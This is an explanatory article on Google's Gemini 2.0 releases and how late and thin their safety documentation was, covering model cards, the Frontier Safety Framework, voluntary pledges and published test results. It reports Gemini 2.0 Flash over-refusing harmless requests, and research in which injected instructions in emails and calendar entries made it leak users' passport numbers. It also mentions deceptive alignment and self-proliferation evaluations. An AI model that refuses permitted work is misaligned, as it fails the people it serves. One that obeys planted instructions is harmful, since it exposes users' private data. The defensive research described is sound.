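# The Gemini 2.0 launch and its safety documentation

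## What Google had promised to publish about its models

Gemini is the family of AI models that Google has developed since 2023, mainly through its research division, Google DeepMind. On 11 December 2024 Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash as an "experimental" model, together with prototype AI agents such as Project Mariner, which operates a web browser for a user. Google described its safety work in general terms in the announcement. The model card for Flash, a short document on the model's purpose, testing and limits, is dated 15 April 2025, four months after the release.

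How serious that gap is depends on what Google had given people reason to expect. By December 2024 there was plenty of evidence of that, starting with a documentation format developed largely by Google's own researchers.

### Model cards, technical reports and system cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) recommended that developers release machine learning models with a one- or two-page record of how well each model works, and for whom. Eight of its nine authors gave Google addresses. It argued that developers supplied little of this information, so people found systematic errors only once a model was in use. In one of its examples, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on groups such as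 darker-skinned women.

The proposed card has nine sections:

| Section | What the authors asked for |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version and type of model; training algorithms, parameters and features; paper, citation, licence and a contact for questions |
| Intended use | Primary uses, primary users, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment or conditions across which performance may vary |
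| Metrics | Performance measures, decision thresholds, approaches to variation |
| Evaluation data | Datasets, the reasons for choosing them, and preprocessing |
| Training data | The same detail where possible; otherwise a minimum, such as how the data divide across the relevant factors |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor alone and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | No set prompts |
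| Caveats and recommendations | No set prompts |

Mitchell and colleagues cared most about breaking results down by group, and they had fairly narrow models in mind. Their two worked examples are a detector of smiling faces and a classifier of toxic comments. None of the nine headings concerns help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, which now take up much of the safety reporting on large models. But they expected developers to adapt the list, and they accepted that companies would keep some training techniques private. They state plainly that documentation should accompany the released model.

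A technical report is a paper-like account of a model or model family, covering architecture, training, benchmark scores and sometimes safety tests. Google's *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) describes the company's model cards as summaries of its technical reports in a "nutrition label" format. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) states that the company publishes a detailed technical report once per model family, and that the next one would follow the general availability of the 2.5 series, meaning its release as a finished product. On that schedule, anyone using an early version of a model has to rely on the model card.

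Some developers, including OpenAI, call their safety report on a model or product a "system card". Journalists tend to use the term interchangeably with "model card". In the Fortune article *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) used both terms for the same missing document.

### What Google published for Gemini 1.0 and 1.5

Google released the first Gemini 1.0 models in December 2023. The family had three sizes: Ultra, Pro and Nano. In the first edition of the technical report, *Gemini* (2023), Google's Gemini Team wrote about safety mostly as a process and said it would share more in an upcoming report. The team presented model cards as a tool for "internal documentation" that would also inform what Google told outsiders.

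In the revised edition, the team went much further and distinguished several kinds of test. The developers ran development evaluations to improve the model during training. A group outside the development team ran assurance evaluations, which inform release decisions. That group hid its test data from the developers and gave them only high-level findings, so that nobody could train the model to pass the tests. Specialist staff also deliberately attacked the model, a practice called red teaming. They found that early versions were vulnerable to simple jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its safety training) and to prompt injection. The team said it had mitigated this in later versions.

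The revised edition also had a table of dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone cause large-scale harm. It covered five areas:

- **Cyberattacks.** The models tried capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system, with access to a command line. Ultra solved various entry-level challenges, but all the models struggled when a challenge required longer exploration and planning. Their accuracy at spotting vulnerabilities in source code was "notably low".
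- **Persuasion and deception.** In one-to-one conversations with human participants, the models sometimes deceived or influenced people. The overall results were mixed.
- **Self-proliferation.** Agents built on Pro and Ultra attempted tasks relevant to acquiring resources and improving themselves, and were not close to succeeding on most of them.
- **Situational awareness.** Without hints, the models generally failed to notice opportunities to modify the infrastructure around them.
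- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.** Experts graded answers to 50 adversarial questions each on biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and the team scored more than 360 closed-ended questions on chemical hazards. It concluded that the models were unlikely to provide information leading to catastrophic harm.

Google also let a few independent groups test a December 2023 version of Ultra over several weeks. The groups could query the model but had no access to its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. They designed their own tests on subjects including autonomous replication, cyber capabilities and societal risks. Google described how the groups worked but left out their findings.

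*Gemini* was broad for its time, and critics can use it as a baseline for calling later documents thin, but it often lacks numbers. The table describes its results in words, without scores. On content safety, the team reported "sequential improvement" in violation rates, the share of test prompts that draw an answer breaking Google's content policy, but did not publish the rates. The paper does give figures elsewhere. For example, factuality training cut Gemini Pro's rate of inaccurate answers on one test set from 7.9% to 3.4%. The model card for Ultra, in an appendix, lists both computing requirements and model statistics as "Not reported" and refers the reader back to the main text for most safety matters. For Gemini 1.5 in 2024, Google again published a technical report with a model card in the appendix.

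The fuller account of the dangerous capability tests came on 21 March 2024, when Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, presented a programme of evaluations that they had piloted on Gemini models. They grouped the tests under five topics:

1. persuasion and deception
2. cybersecurity
3. self-proliferation
4. self-reasoning and self-modification
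5. biological and nuclear risk

They found no evidence of strong dangerous capabilities in the models they tested, though they flagged "early warning signs".

That paper appeared more than three months after the first Gemini models. This somewhat weakens the contrast with Gemini 2.0, since detailed results had come after a launch before. The two launches differed in what readers had in the meantime. In December 2023 they had a technical report with a safety section, though a general one, and the table of results followed before the March paper.

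### The Frontier Safety Framework

On 17 May 2024, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) announced a policy on when Google commits itself to running such tests. Version 1.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* is built around "Critical Capability Levels", levels of ability at which a model may pose heightened risk unless the developer takes countermeasures. Google derived them by identifying the main paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then the minimum set of abilities each path requires. The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. One cybersecurity level, for example, is the ability to fully automate opportunistic attacks against organisations with weak defences.

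Google planned "early warning evaluations" to detect when a model was approaching a critical level, with a threshold set low enough to leave a safety margin before the next round of testing. It aimed to run them at every sixfold increase in effective compute and for every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main training run. Effective compute is a single measure that combines model size, data, algorithmic progress and computing power. Google roughly estimated that a sixfold increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. If a model reached the threshold before suitable protections were ready, Google would pause deployment or development, or add further protocols to control the risk.

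These rules tie testing to progress in training, so a public launch does not by itself trigger an evaluation, whether Google calls the launch experimental or final. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash in December 2024, before its early 2025 target for putting the framework into practice. Version 1.0 does not require Google to publish evaluation results. Google promised to publish substantive revisions of the policy, and said it was "exploring internal policies" on alerting relevant bodies when a model met an evaluation threshold.

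Version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 4 February 2025, loosened the triggers for evaluation. Google dropped the sixfold and three-month intervals and instead intended to evaluate its most powerful frontier models "regularly", along with any of them that might show an exceptional jump in capability. It also dropped autonomy as a separate misuse domain, widened biosecurity to include chemical, radiological and nuclear attacks, and added a section on deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control.

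A new provision applies only to models that have reached a critical level for misuse. Google may move such a model to general availability only after a corporate governance body has approved a safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that the developer has reduced the severe risks to an appropriate level. A footnote defines general availability as public deployment for production use without significant restrictions on users or uses. An "experimental" release, which Google offers for feedback before production, seems to fall outside that definition, even if anyone can sign up for it.

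Under version 2.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google "aim[s] to share information" with the appropriate government authorities. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a site on AI companies' safety practices, quoted that sentence among others as evidence that the policy was "not very commitment-y". He has a point, because the policy describes what Google intends, aims or expects to do far more often than what it commits to do. The rules on evaluation and mitigation also don't require Google to publish its test results. Google has since issued version 3.0 in September 2025 and version 3.1 in April 2026.

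### Three voluntary pledges

If Google owed the public a safety report, the obligation most likely came from three pledges it made alongside other companies, none of which is a law. Nolan and Kahn quoted the main passages of these pledges.

The White House commitments of July 2023 are the most specific about content. Google agreed to publish reports that include its safety evaluations, including those of dangerous capabilities where they can be disclosed responsibly. The reports should also describe weaknesses that limit where the model should be used, the results of adversarial testing, and risks to society, including unfairness and bias. The pledge covers major public releases of models more powerful than the current state of the art. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which belongs to Google's faster and cheaper line of models, arguably did not meet that condition. Nolan and Kahn thought that a later model,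 Gemini 2.5 Pro, "almost certainly" did.

In October 2023, after a meeting of the G7 governments in Hiroshima, Google committed to a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Under the code, developers should "publicly report" their advanced systems' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. This provision covers more systems than the White House text, which applies only to systems that beat the state of the art. It is also vaguer, so a few paragraphs of general description might satisfy it.

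The Frontier AI Safety Commitments date from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, though some press accounts say February. Sixteen companies signed at the summit and four more have joined since, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The signatories agreed to publish protocols for evaluating and mitigating severe risks, and the Frontier Safety Framework is such a protocol. They also promised "public transparency on the implementation" of their safety evaluations, and agreed to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments and academics help assess the risks.

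Under the Seoul pledge, a company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The company should then share the more detailed information with its home government, which for Google is the US government. Of the other two quoted passages, only the White House one has an exception, which is limited to dangerous capability results.

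None of the quoted wording sets a deadline for publication or mentions experimental or preview versions. The White House passage applies based on whether a release is public and how powerful the model is, so it is hard to read a label such as "experimental" as an exemption. But without a deadline, a company that published four months late could still say that it had published, and that possibility comes up throughout the later argument over whether Google broke its word.

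### Google's statement of February 2025

Google restated its practice in its *Responsible AI Progress Report* of February 2025. It listed documenting training techniques in technical reports and model cards among its governance requirements for models, and wrote that it publishes such documents "regularly". It said it publishes model cards for its "most capable models and open models" to give downstream developers vital information and to help policy leaders assess a model's safety. A case study in the report traced model cards back to the paper by Mitchell and colleagues and gave the card for Imagen 3, an image generator, as a recent example.

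Google did not define "most capable" and gave no timetable. When the statement appeared, Gemini 2.0 Flash had been out for about two months, and its model card was still about two months away.

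## What Google said about safety when it released Gemini 2.0

Google released the Gemini 2.0 models over about three months, most of them labeled "experimental". The accompanying safety information consisted of a few paragraphs in two blog posts and some short warnings in release notes. The dates below come from Google's release notes for its Gemini chatbot app and from its changelog for developers.

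| Date | Release | Who could use it | Safety information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 December 2024 | 2.0 Flash, experimental | All developers; Gemini users worldwide | A general passage in the launch post; a warning that the model could behave unexpectedly and make mistakes |
| 17 December | Gemini-exp-1206, experimental | Subscribers to Gemini Advanced, the paid version of the app | The same warning |
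| 19 December, updated 21 January 2025 | 2.0 Flash Thinking, experimental | Developers | None in the changelog |
| 30 January | 2.0 Flash, without the label | All users of the Gemini app | None in the release notes |
| 5 February | 2.0 Flash, general availability | Developers, including for production use | Two paragraphs in a blog post about the 2.0 models |
| 5 February | 2.0 Pro, experimental | Developers; Gemini Advanced subscribers | The same two paragraphs; the December warning |
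| 5 February | 2.0 Flash Thinking, experimental | All users of the Gemini app | The same two paragraphs; a warning that the model could make mistakes |
| 13 March | Improved 2.0 Flash Thinking, experimental | All users of the Gemini app | None in the release notes |

### From the December launch to March

In *Introducing Gemini 2.0*, Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called Gemini 2.0 "our most capable model yet". Demis Hassabis (2024), who runs Google DeepMind, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, wrote the rest of the launch post. Any developer could use 2.0 Flash at launch, and anyone with the Gemini app could pick a chat version from a menu on the website. Google gave only early-access partners image generation and text-to-speech. It also began limited tests of Gemini 2.0 in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search engine, which Pichai said reached a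 billion people.

Six days later Google gave paying subscribers a model called Gemini-exp-1206. Documentation Google published later lists its base model as Gemini 2.0 Pro, so subscribers had an early 2.0 Pro seven weeks before Google announced a model of that name.

Flash Thinking is a version of 2.0 Flash that Google trained to break a prompt into steps and show its reasoning to the user. One variant could also work with YouTube, Search and Maps. Google released Flash Thinking to developers on 19 December and made it free to all Gemini app users on 5 February. Google's announcement of the app release, *Access the latest 2.0 experimental models in the Gemini app*, described the model as "currently ranked as the world's best model". The announcement didn't name the ranking or give any safety information.

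On 13 March Google released an improved version of Flash Thinking that could also connect to a user's calendar, tasks and photos. It began using the model to run Deep Research, which searches the web and writes long reports, and let free users try the tool. Two days later, 9to5Google's *Google rolling out latest Gemini 2.0 models, free Deep Research to Android* (2025) reported that all free users had access to Flash Thinking, which Google still called experimental.

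On 30 January Google made the ordinary 2.0 Flash the model behind the Gemini app, and Android Authority's *Gemini 2.0 Flash is finally ready for prime time* (2025) noted that it was no longer labelled "experimental". Google made it generally available to developers on 5 February, a little later than the January date in the launch post.

Google's (2025) announcement of 5 February included two short paragraphs on safety. One describes a training method in which Gemini criticises its own responses. According to Google, this gave more accurate feedback and improved the model's handling of sensitive prompts. The other mentions automated red teaming, in which software rather than staff carries out the attacks. Google was using it to look for risks including indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an AI system is likely to retrieve. Neither paragraph contains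 a figure. A companion post for developers, *Gemini 2.0* (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025), covers features, prices and benchmark scores but not safety.

Those two short paragraphs matter because in the same post Google told developers they could now build production applications with 2.0 Flash. Even someone who thinks an experimental model needs no safety report would expect one at that point, but the model card is dated ten weeks later.

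### The December safety statement

Google's fullest statement on safety from this period is the section of the launch post headed "Building responsibly in the agentic era". ("Agentic" AI takes actions for a user as well as answering questions.) Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu first describe Google's general approach, which they call "exploratory and gradual". They mention research on several prototypes, repeated rounds of safety training, work with trusted testers and outside experts, and "extensive risk assessments and safety and assurance evaluations".

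The last item is the most important because in it Google told the public that staff outside the development team were testing Gemini 2.0, as they had tested earlier models. Google did not describe the tests or their results, or name the outside experts. The passage also does not mention the Frontier Safety Framework, then seven months old, or tests of whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

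Five examples follow. They differ a good deal in kind, and only one describes a finished safeguard.

Google first reports that it worked with its Responsibility and Safety Committee, a "longstanding internal review group", to identify and understand potential risks. Google does not say here which risks the committee found or whether the committee set conditions for the release.

The example on red teaming has more substance. According to Google, Gemini 2.0's reasoning abilities had improved its AI-assisted red teaming, which could now detect risks and also automatically generate evaluations and training data to reduce them. Google concluded that it could now "more efficiently optimize the model for safety at scale", but gave no numbers to support this. If one system writes both the safety tests and the training data, a model may learn to pass that system's tests without becoming much safer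 elsewhere. Google may well have kept some test data hidden from the developers, as it had with earlier models, but it didn't mention this in the post.

Google wrote that it planned to "continue to evaluate and train the model" across image and audio input and output. Only selected partners could generate images or speech, which was in effect a stronger safeguard for output than this plan. But every developer could already send the model images, video and audio, and on the same day Google released an interface for streaming live audio and video to it.

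The one finished safeguard was a set of built-in controls that let users delete their sessions with Project Astra, a prototype assistant that some testers were using on Android phones. Astra could remember up to ten minutes of a session, as well as earlier conversations. Google's other work on Astra was still research, which included "exploring potential mitigations" for people who share sensitive information by accident and studying how to keep agents from taking unintended actions.

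The final example is about prompt injection and Project Mariner, the browser agent. Google wrote that it was "working to ensure" that the model learned to put the user's instructions ahead of instructions planted by third parties. It then wrote that this "prevents users from being exposed to fraud and phishing attempts", for instance through malicious text hidden in emails or websites. The two statements don't fit together well, because unfinished work can't yet have prevented the problem. Google only later measured and published how often such attacks succeeded against Gemini 2.0.

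The passage contains no safety measurements, such as a violation rate or a success rate for attacks. Elsewhere in the post, Google did report performance results. It said that 2.0 Flash beat 1.5 Pro on key benchmarks at twice the speed, and it gave a precise score for Mariner, a prototype that the public couldn't use.

### How Project Mariner worked

Mariner ran as an experimental extension to Google's Chrome browser. A user described a task in ordinary language. The agent then read the browser screen as an image, along with the underlying text, code and forms, worked out what to do, and typed, scrolled and clicked to do it. A later version of Google DeepMind's page *Project Mariner* divides this into observing, planning and acting. In one of the page's examples, Mariner opens a family recipe in the user's online files, identifies the missing ingredients and adds them to a basket on a grocery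 site.

Google's launch post reported that Mariner, working as a single agent, scored 83.5% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of complete tasks on real websites. It therefore failed about one task in six. Google called the score state of the art but conceded that Mariner was slow and not always accurate. The score is little evidence of safety, since WebVoyager measures whether an agent completes its task. An agent could do well on it and still obey a malicious instruction on a hostile page.

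Google described three limits on what Mariner could do and who could use it:

- It could type, scroll or click only in the browser's active tab.
- It asked the user for final confirmation before "certain sensitive actions, like purchasing something".
- Only trusted testers had access.

Readers can judge these design features without test results. The active-tab rule stops the agent from acting unseen in another tab, such as one with an open bank account. It does less against prompt injection, because the page in the active tab may itself contain the attack. The confirmation step protects against unwanted purchases, but purchasing is the only sensitive action Google named, so it is unclear what else the step covers. For example, the agent might or might not have asked for confirmation before typing a home address into a fraudulent form.

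Restricting access to trusted testers was probably the strongest of the three measures, but it was temporary. Google DeepMind later offered Mariner to US subscribers of its AI Ultra plan. By then the agent could work on several tasks at once in browsers on virtual machines, which are simulated computers separate from the user's own. The active-tab rule is very unlikely to have survived that change in its original form. The later page's safety section is a single sentence saying that Google DeepMind recognises its responsibility and aims "to prioritize safety and security". Google has since closed Mariner and moved many of its features into other products, as Android Authority reported.

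Two competitors released similar agents at about the same time, and both published more about safety than Google did. In October 2024, Anthropic released "computer use", which lets its Claude model operate a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard, as a public beta for developers. It published an addendum to the underlying model's model card with the release. In January 2025, OpenAI released its browser agent, Operator, to US subscribers of ChatGPT Pro and published a system card the same day, including results of prompt injection tests.

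Comparing those two products with Mariner is a little unfair to Google, because paying customers could use both of them while Mariner was still limited to testers. A fairer comparison is with 2.0 Flash, which was available to far more people than either agent and had no safety document of its own.

### What "experimental" meant

Before the launch, Google had defined the "experimental" label in developer documentation from November 2024, describing experimental models as previews that were "not for production use". Google said it released them to gather feedback, get updates to developers quickly, and "highlight the pace of innovation happening at Google". It could swap one experimental model for another without notice and did not guarantee that any of them would become a stable product. On the same page, Google wrote that these models "are available for all users".

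The label was therefore a warning about reliability and support, and against building a business on a model that Google might withdraw at short notice. The definition does not restrict who may use the model, and it does not cover how much safety testing Google has done or what it will publish.

The September 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* bars customers from using such products "for commercial or production purposes" unless Google permits it in writing. These terms are later than the Gemini 2.0 launch, but they match the rule in the November 2024 documentation.

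The "experimental" label was also fairly new. The developer changelog lists the first experimental Gemini model, a new version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 1 August 2024, and three more on 27 August. Most of these were updates to models that Google had made generally available in May and covered in the Gemini 1.5 technical report, so developers who tried them could at least read about closely related models.

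That began to change in November, when Google released two models whose documentation called the base model "Gemini" without a version number. In the December launch post, Google wrote that it had been sharing early versions of Gemini 2.0 with developers "over the past month", so some developers had probably used it before they knew it existed. With 2.0 Flash, Google used the label to introduce a new generation, which no earlier report covered.

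### How limited the releases were

"Exploratory and gradual" is a reasonable description of Google's approach to the prototypes. Trusted testers were using Mariner and Astra, and Google planned to try Astra on prototype glasses with only a small group. Google's shorter launch summary, *Gemini 2.0*, ties the gradual approach to "these projects", meaning the prototypes.

The description fits 2.0 Flash much less well. Its restrictions were mostly technical: some output types were missing, some app features didn't work with it, and developers could not rely on it in finished products. A ban on production use barely affects people who chat with the model in an app, since they aren't building products. It also does little to prevent misuse, because someone seeking help with a cyberattack needs only access to the model, which the Gemini app provided worldwide.

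The model was also close to the best available. *Gemini 2.0 Flash (Dec 2024)*, an entry in the research organisation Epoch AI's database of AI models, ranks it second of 94 tracked models at the time of its release. The model scores 135 on Epoch AI's index of overall capability, one point behind an OpenAI model from September 2024. Its ranking gives Google some grounds for treating 2.0 Flash as outside the 2023 White House pledge. That defence is harder to make for Flash Thinking, which Google advertised as the world's best model when it gave the app's users free access.

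The main public criticism came only in April 2025. By then Google had released a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the same way. Google made it available to paying subscribers as an experimental model on 25 March and to all Gemini users four days later.

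## The safety results Google published later

In April 2025 Google published model cards for two of the four Gemini 2.0 models it had released since December. As of November 2026 it had published none for the other two.

| Model | First release | Finished release | Model card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 Flash | 11 December 2024, experimental | 5 February 2025 | 15 April 2025 | 125 days; 69 from general availability |
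| 2.0 Flash-Lite | 5 February 2025, public preview | 25 February 2025 | 10 April 2025 | 64 days; 44 from the finished release |
| 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024, experimental | None by mid-2025 | None | – |
| 2.0 Pro | 5 February 2025, experimental | None | None | – |

The card dates come from *Model cards*, a list on Google DeepMind's website. The list doesn't separate first publication from later updates, so an earlier version of the Flash-Lite card may have existed. Google's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Model Card* (2025) is itself dated 15 April. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 2.0 model family expands with Flash-Lite and Pro* reported Flash-Lite's public preview in February. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite* gives 25 February as the release date of the version that Google kept available until June 2026.

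Google DeepMind notes in a footnote to the list that it released 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only". This seems meant to explain the missing card. The footnote doesn't mention Flash Thinking, which was free to all users of the Gemini app.

That reason for Pro can't explain why Flash spent 69 days as a finished product without a card. Google also published a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, while that model was still a "preview", so an unfinished model could have one.

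A lack of test results doesn't seem to explain the delay either. Google wrote in the Flash card that it did its evaluations and red teaming "prior to release". The card's benchmark table also labels Flash-Lite a "public preview", a stage that apparently ended on 25 February. Google probably had much of the card's content weeks before publishing it.

### What the Flash card contains

The six-page card gives scores on 13 capability benchmarks for 2.0 Flash and three other Gemini models. Flash scored higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro on a set of hard mathematics problems (90.9% against 86.5%) and lower on a test of very long inputs (70.5% against 82.6%).

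The safety results are much thinner. There are five, all from automated tests, and each is only a comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Automated test | Change from Gemini 1.5 Pro | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Text safety | -1.0% | Fewer violations |
| Multilingual safety | -1.0% | Fewer violations |
| Tone of refusals | +1.5% | Better tone |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | No change | – |
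| Safety of text answers to images | +1.5% | More violations |

Google describes these as "absolute" changes, so -1.0% means the violation rate fell by one percentage point. The results don't include the rate itself, and readers can't calculate it from the change alone.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1.5 Pro broke the policy on 10% of the test prompts and 2.0 Flash on 9%. The card would show -1.0%, as it would if the rates were 2% and 1%. In the first case, 2.0 Flash would break the policy only slightly less often than 1.5 Pro, but in the second it would do so half as often. Google must have had both rates, because it needed them to calculate the difference.

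The same goes for the regression on images. A rise of 1.5 points would more than double a hypothetical rate of 1% but barely change one of 30%. Google also left out the number of prompts in each test, so readers can't tell whether a one-point change is more than noise.

The card briefly covers assurance evaluations, the tests run by staff outside the development team. Google reported that the 2.0 models had lower violation rates than 1.5 Pro for most types of input and output. They did slightly worse when answering prompts with images, "though the overall violation rates remained low". These tests are better evidence than the five automated ones because the developers never saw the prompts, but Google gave no figures for them and didn't define "low".

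Google named over-refusal and tone as the main problems under "known safety limitations". Flash sometimes declined harmless questions, such as "Do I sound Italian?", and its refusals could still come across as "preachy". These are odd choices for the main safety limitations, because the card never mentions prompt injection, which Google's own researchers found to be a serious weakness of the model.

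Google also listed Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among the tests it had run, and linked to the framework. It gave no results from them and did not state that Flash had stayed below every critical capability level. By comparison, the revised technical report on Gemini 1.0 had described its dangerous capability results in words, area by area.

### The promised technical report

Google wrote at the top of the Flash card that a detailed technical report would accompany its model cards "once per model family's release". A day later, in another card, Google postponed the next report until the 2.5 series was finished and called 2.5 Pro "the next iteration in the Gemini 2.0 series". This made it less clear which family was due a report.

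Google doesn't appear to have published a separate report on Gemini 2.0. The closest is *Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report by Google's Gemini Team from June 2025, six months after the first 2.0 release. It covers 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite as earlier members of a "Gemini 2.X" family. Most of its safety section is about the 2.5 models, but it includes some information that the Flash model card lacked.

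The most useful addition is a set of absolute violation rates. Google used other Gemini models to write ordinary-language prompts meant to draw out answers that broke its policy on dangerous content, and further Gemini models to judge the answers. The violation rate was 25.2% for 2.0 Flash, compared with 38.3% for 1.5 Flash and 43.5% for 1.5 Pro. On this test, 2.0 Flash was considerably safer than its predecessors and about as safe as the newer 2.5 Flash, which had a rate of 26.9%.

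The attackers were adjusting their prompts to make the model fail, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of ordinary requests went wrong. They also can't supply the rates missing from the card, which come from different tests. But they show how little readers could learn from the card. It reports a gain of one point over 1.5 Pro on text safety, while the later figures show a gain of 18 points under attack.

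*Gemini 2.5* also has a table of relative results like the card's, but it compares 2.0 Flash with 1.5 Flash. English text violations fell by 12.7%, violations in other languages fell by 7.8%, and violations in answers to images rose by 5.2%. Google's reviewers found none of the image failures "egregious". Helpfulness and instruction following got worse by 13.2%, whereas the card had shown no change in instruction following compared with 1.5 Pro.

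Google had updated some of the automated tests in the meantime and used a different baseline, so the two tables don't contradict each other. Still, over-refusal looks like a bigger problem in the later one. The Gemini Team wrote that the 2.0 models were "substantially safer" than the 1.5 models but refused a wide variety of harmless requests. Some of the gain in safety may therefore have come from the models refusing more requests overall.

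The Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models made fewer unfounded guesses about people in photographs than the 1.5 models did, but they made them more often about people with lighter skin than about people with darker skin. The 2018 paper that proposed model cards recommended this kind of breakdown above all, and the Flash card has none.

The team also tested privacy by sampling more than 700,000 training documents and checking whether the models would continue them word for word, or nearly so. The 2.X models did this much less than earlier Google models, and the team detected no personal information in the text the models reproduced. In a separate test, the team tried to derail the models by filling the prompt with repeated characters. This worked on 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite about 69% of the time, but only about 0.2% of the resulting text matched training data, and much of that was boilerplate.

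### Prompt injection tests

The most detailed safety research on a 2.0 model came out in May 2025. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), all at Google DeepMind, measured how easily hidden instructions could make Gemini leak a user's private data.

Google's team created thousands of artificial conversations in which a user had revealed a private detail, such as a passport number. The user then asked Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar entry, and the text it retrieved contained an instruction to send the detail to an attacker. An attack succeeded only if the model used the right tool and included the right data. The team used three automated methods to write the instructions and tested them on 500 reserved conversations. It reported the best instruction from each method, so the results describe a skilled attacker rather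 than a typical one.

Against a version of 2.0 Flash with no defences, at least one method worked on more than 70% of the test conversations in every setting. The strongest method came close to 100% in nearly every setting. Producing a highly successful instruction cost less than $10.

The team then trained Gemini 2.5 on examples of such attacks paired with the correct response, which is to ignore the instruction and do what the user asked. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the three methods when the target was a passport number:

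| Setting | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 66.2% to 99.8% | 4.2% to 53.6% |
| Calendar | 96.8% to 100% | 0% to 94.6% |

The average fall was about 47 percentage points, but the size varied widely. The strongest method still worked almost every time against the calendar tool, which wasn't part of the training.

Shi and colleagues also show how a safety figure can mislead. When they reused instructions written to defeat Gemini 2.0, the success rate fell from 92% on that model to 18% on Gemini 2.5. They wrote that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had stopped there. The higher rates in the table appeared once they let the attack methods adapt to the new model.

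The results may overstate the risk to users, because the team tested the core model without the further safeguards in the public versions of Gemini and assumed that the model always retrieved the malicious text. The figures therefore don't measure how often an attack on an actual user would have succeeded. One safeguard, a warning in the prompt against revealing private information, was quite effective. It cut the strongest method's success rate against 2.0 in the calendar setting to 10.8%, but it might also stop a user from sharing data on purpose.

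*Gemini 2.5* also compares 2.0 Flash with its predecessor, 1.5 Flash, in the email setting. Two of the three attack methods worked less often on 2.0 Flash, but the success rate of the strongest rose from 82.2% to 98.4%. The Gemini Team attributed the rise to the newer model's greater capability, which gives attackers more to exploit.

Google later published the prompt injection results missing from the Flash model card, and it was unusually frank about them. They came about five months after the launch post, in which Google had described its work on the problem for Project Mariner without giving figures.

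### Dangerous capability results

Google published one dangerous capability result for Gemini 2.0 before the Flash card. In March 2025, *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) reported tests of the experimental version of 2.0 Flash on 50 new hacking challenges. The Google DeepMind researchers had studied more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and picked challenges that matched the stages where attackers usually struggle. The model could run up to 30 commands per challenge.

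The paper's April revision gives two different totals for how many of the 50 challenges the model solved, 12 in the introduction and 11 in the results section. The breakdowns also differ, as one lists no hard challenges solved and the other lists one of 12. The team ran the tests with two sets of supporting software, which might account for the mismatch, but the paper doesn't explain it.

Both versions support Rodriguez and colleagues' judgment that Flash could neither carry out a full attack nor significantly help with a high-impact one. Flash solved some easy challenges but only four of the 28 medium ones. Its success rate was highest at avoiding detection (40%) and lowest at exploiting vulnerabilities (about 6%). It often made simple syntax errors or fell back on generic strategies.

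The Flash card should have included this kind of result. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) announced the work on Google DeepMind's website on 2 April, 13 days before the card's date, but the card doesn't mention it.

For the other areas of the Frontier Safety Framework, the public evidence on 2.0 is mostly indirect. *Gemini 2.5* gives full results for 2.5 Pro, which reached none of the critical capability levels. Since 2.5 Pro was the stronger model, 2.0 Flash very probably didn't reach them either. The paper also includes some 2.0 results for comparison, mainly in cybersecurity and in multiple-choice tests of biology and chemistry. On the older hacking exercises, 2.0 models did nearly as well as 2.5 Pro, which solved 74 of 76 easy challenges and 11 of 13 medium ones.

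A remark on biological, radiological and nuclear risks is more worrying. The team found that 2.5 gave more detailed answers than 2.0, but that much of the content was "already accessible" from 2.0, sometimes with a single prompt. It concluded that no current Gemini model could consistently get someone past the key obstacles to causing harm. That is somewhat reassuring, but Google could have published it with 2.0 in December.

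The Gemini Team also disclosed that Google's external safety testing programme covered 2.0 Pro and 2.5 Pro because it concentrates on the most capable models. As of June 2025, the programme hadn't covered any Flash model. The report's detailed findings are about 2.5 Pro, so there is no published account of what outside testers found in 2.0 Pro, which also has no model card. Flash Thinking doesn't appear in any of the report's safety tables.

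## The dispute over experimental releases and what Google does now

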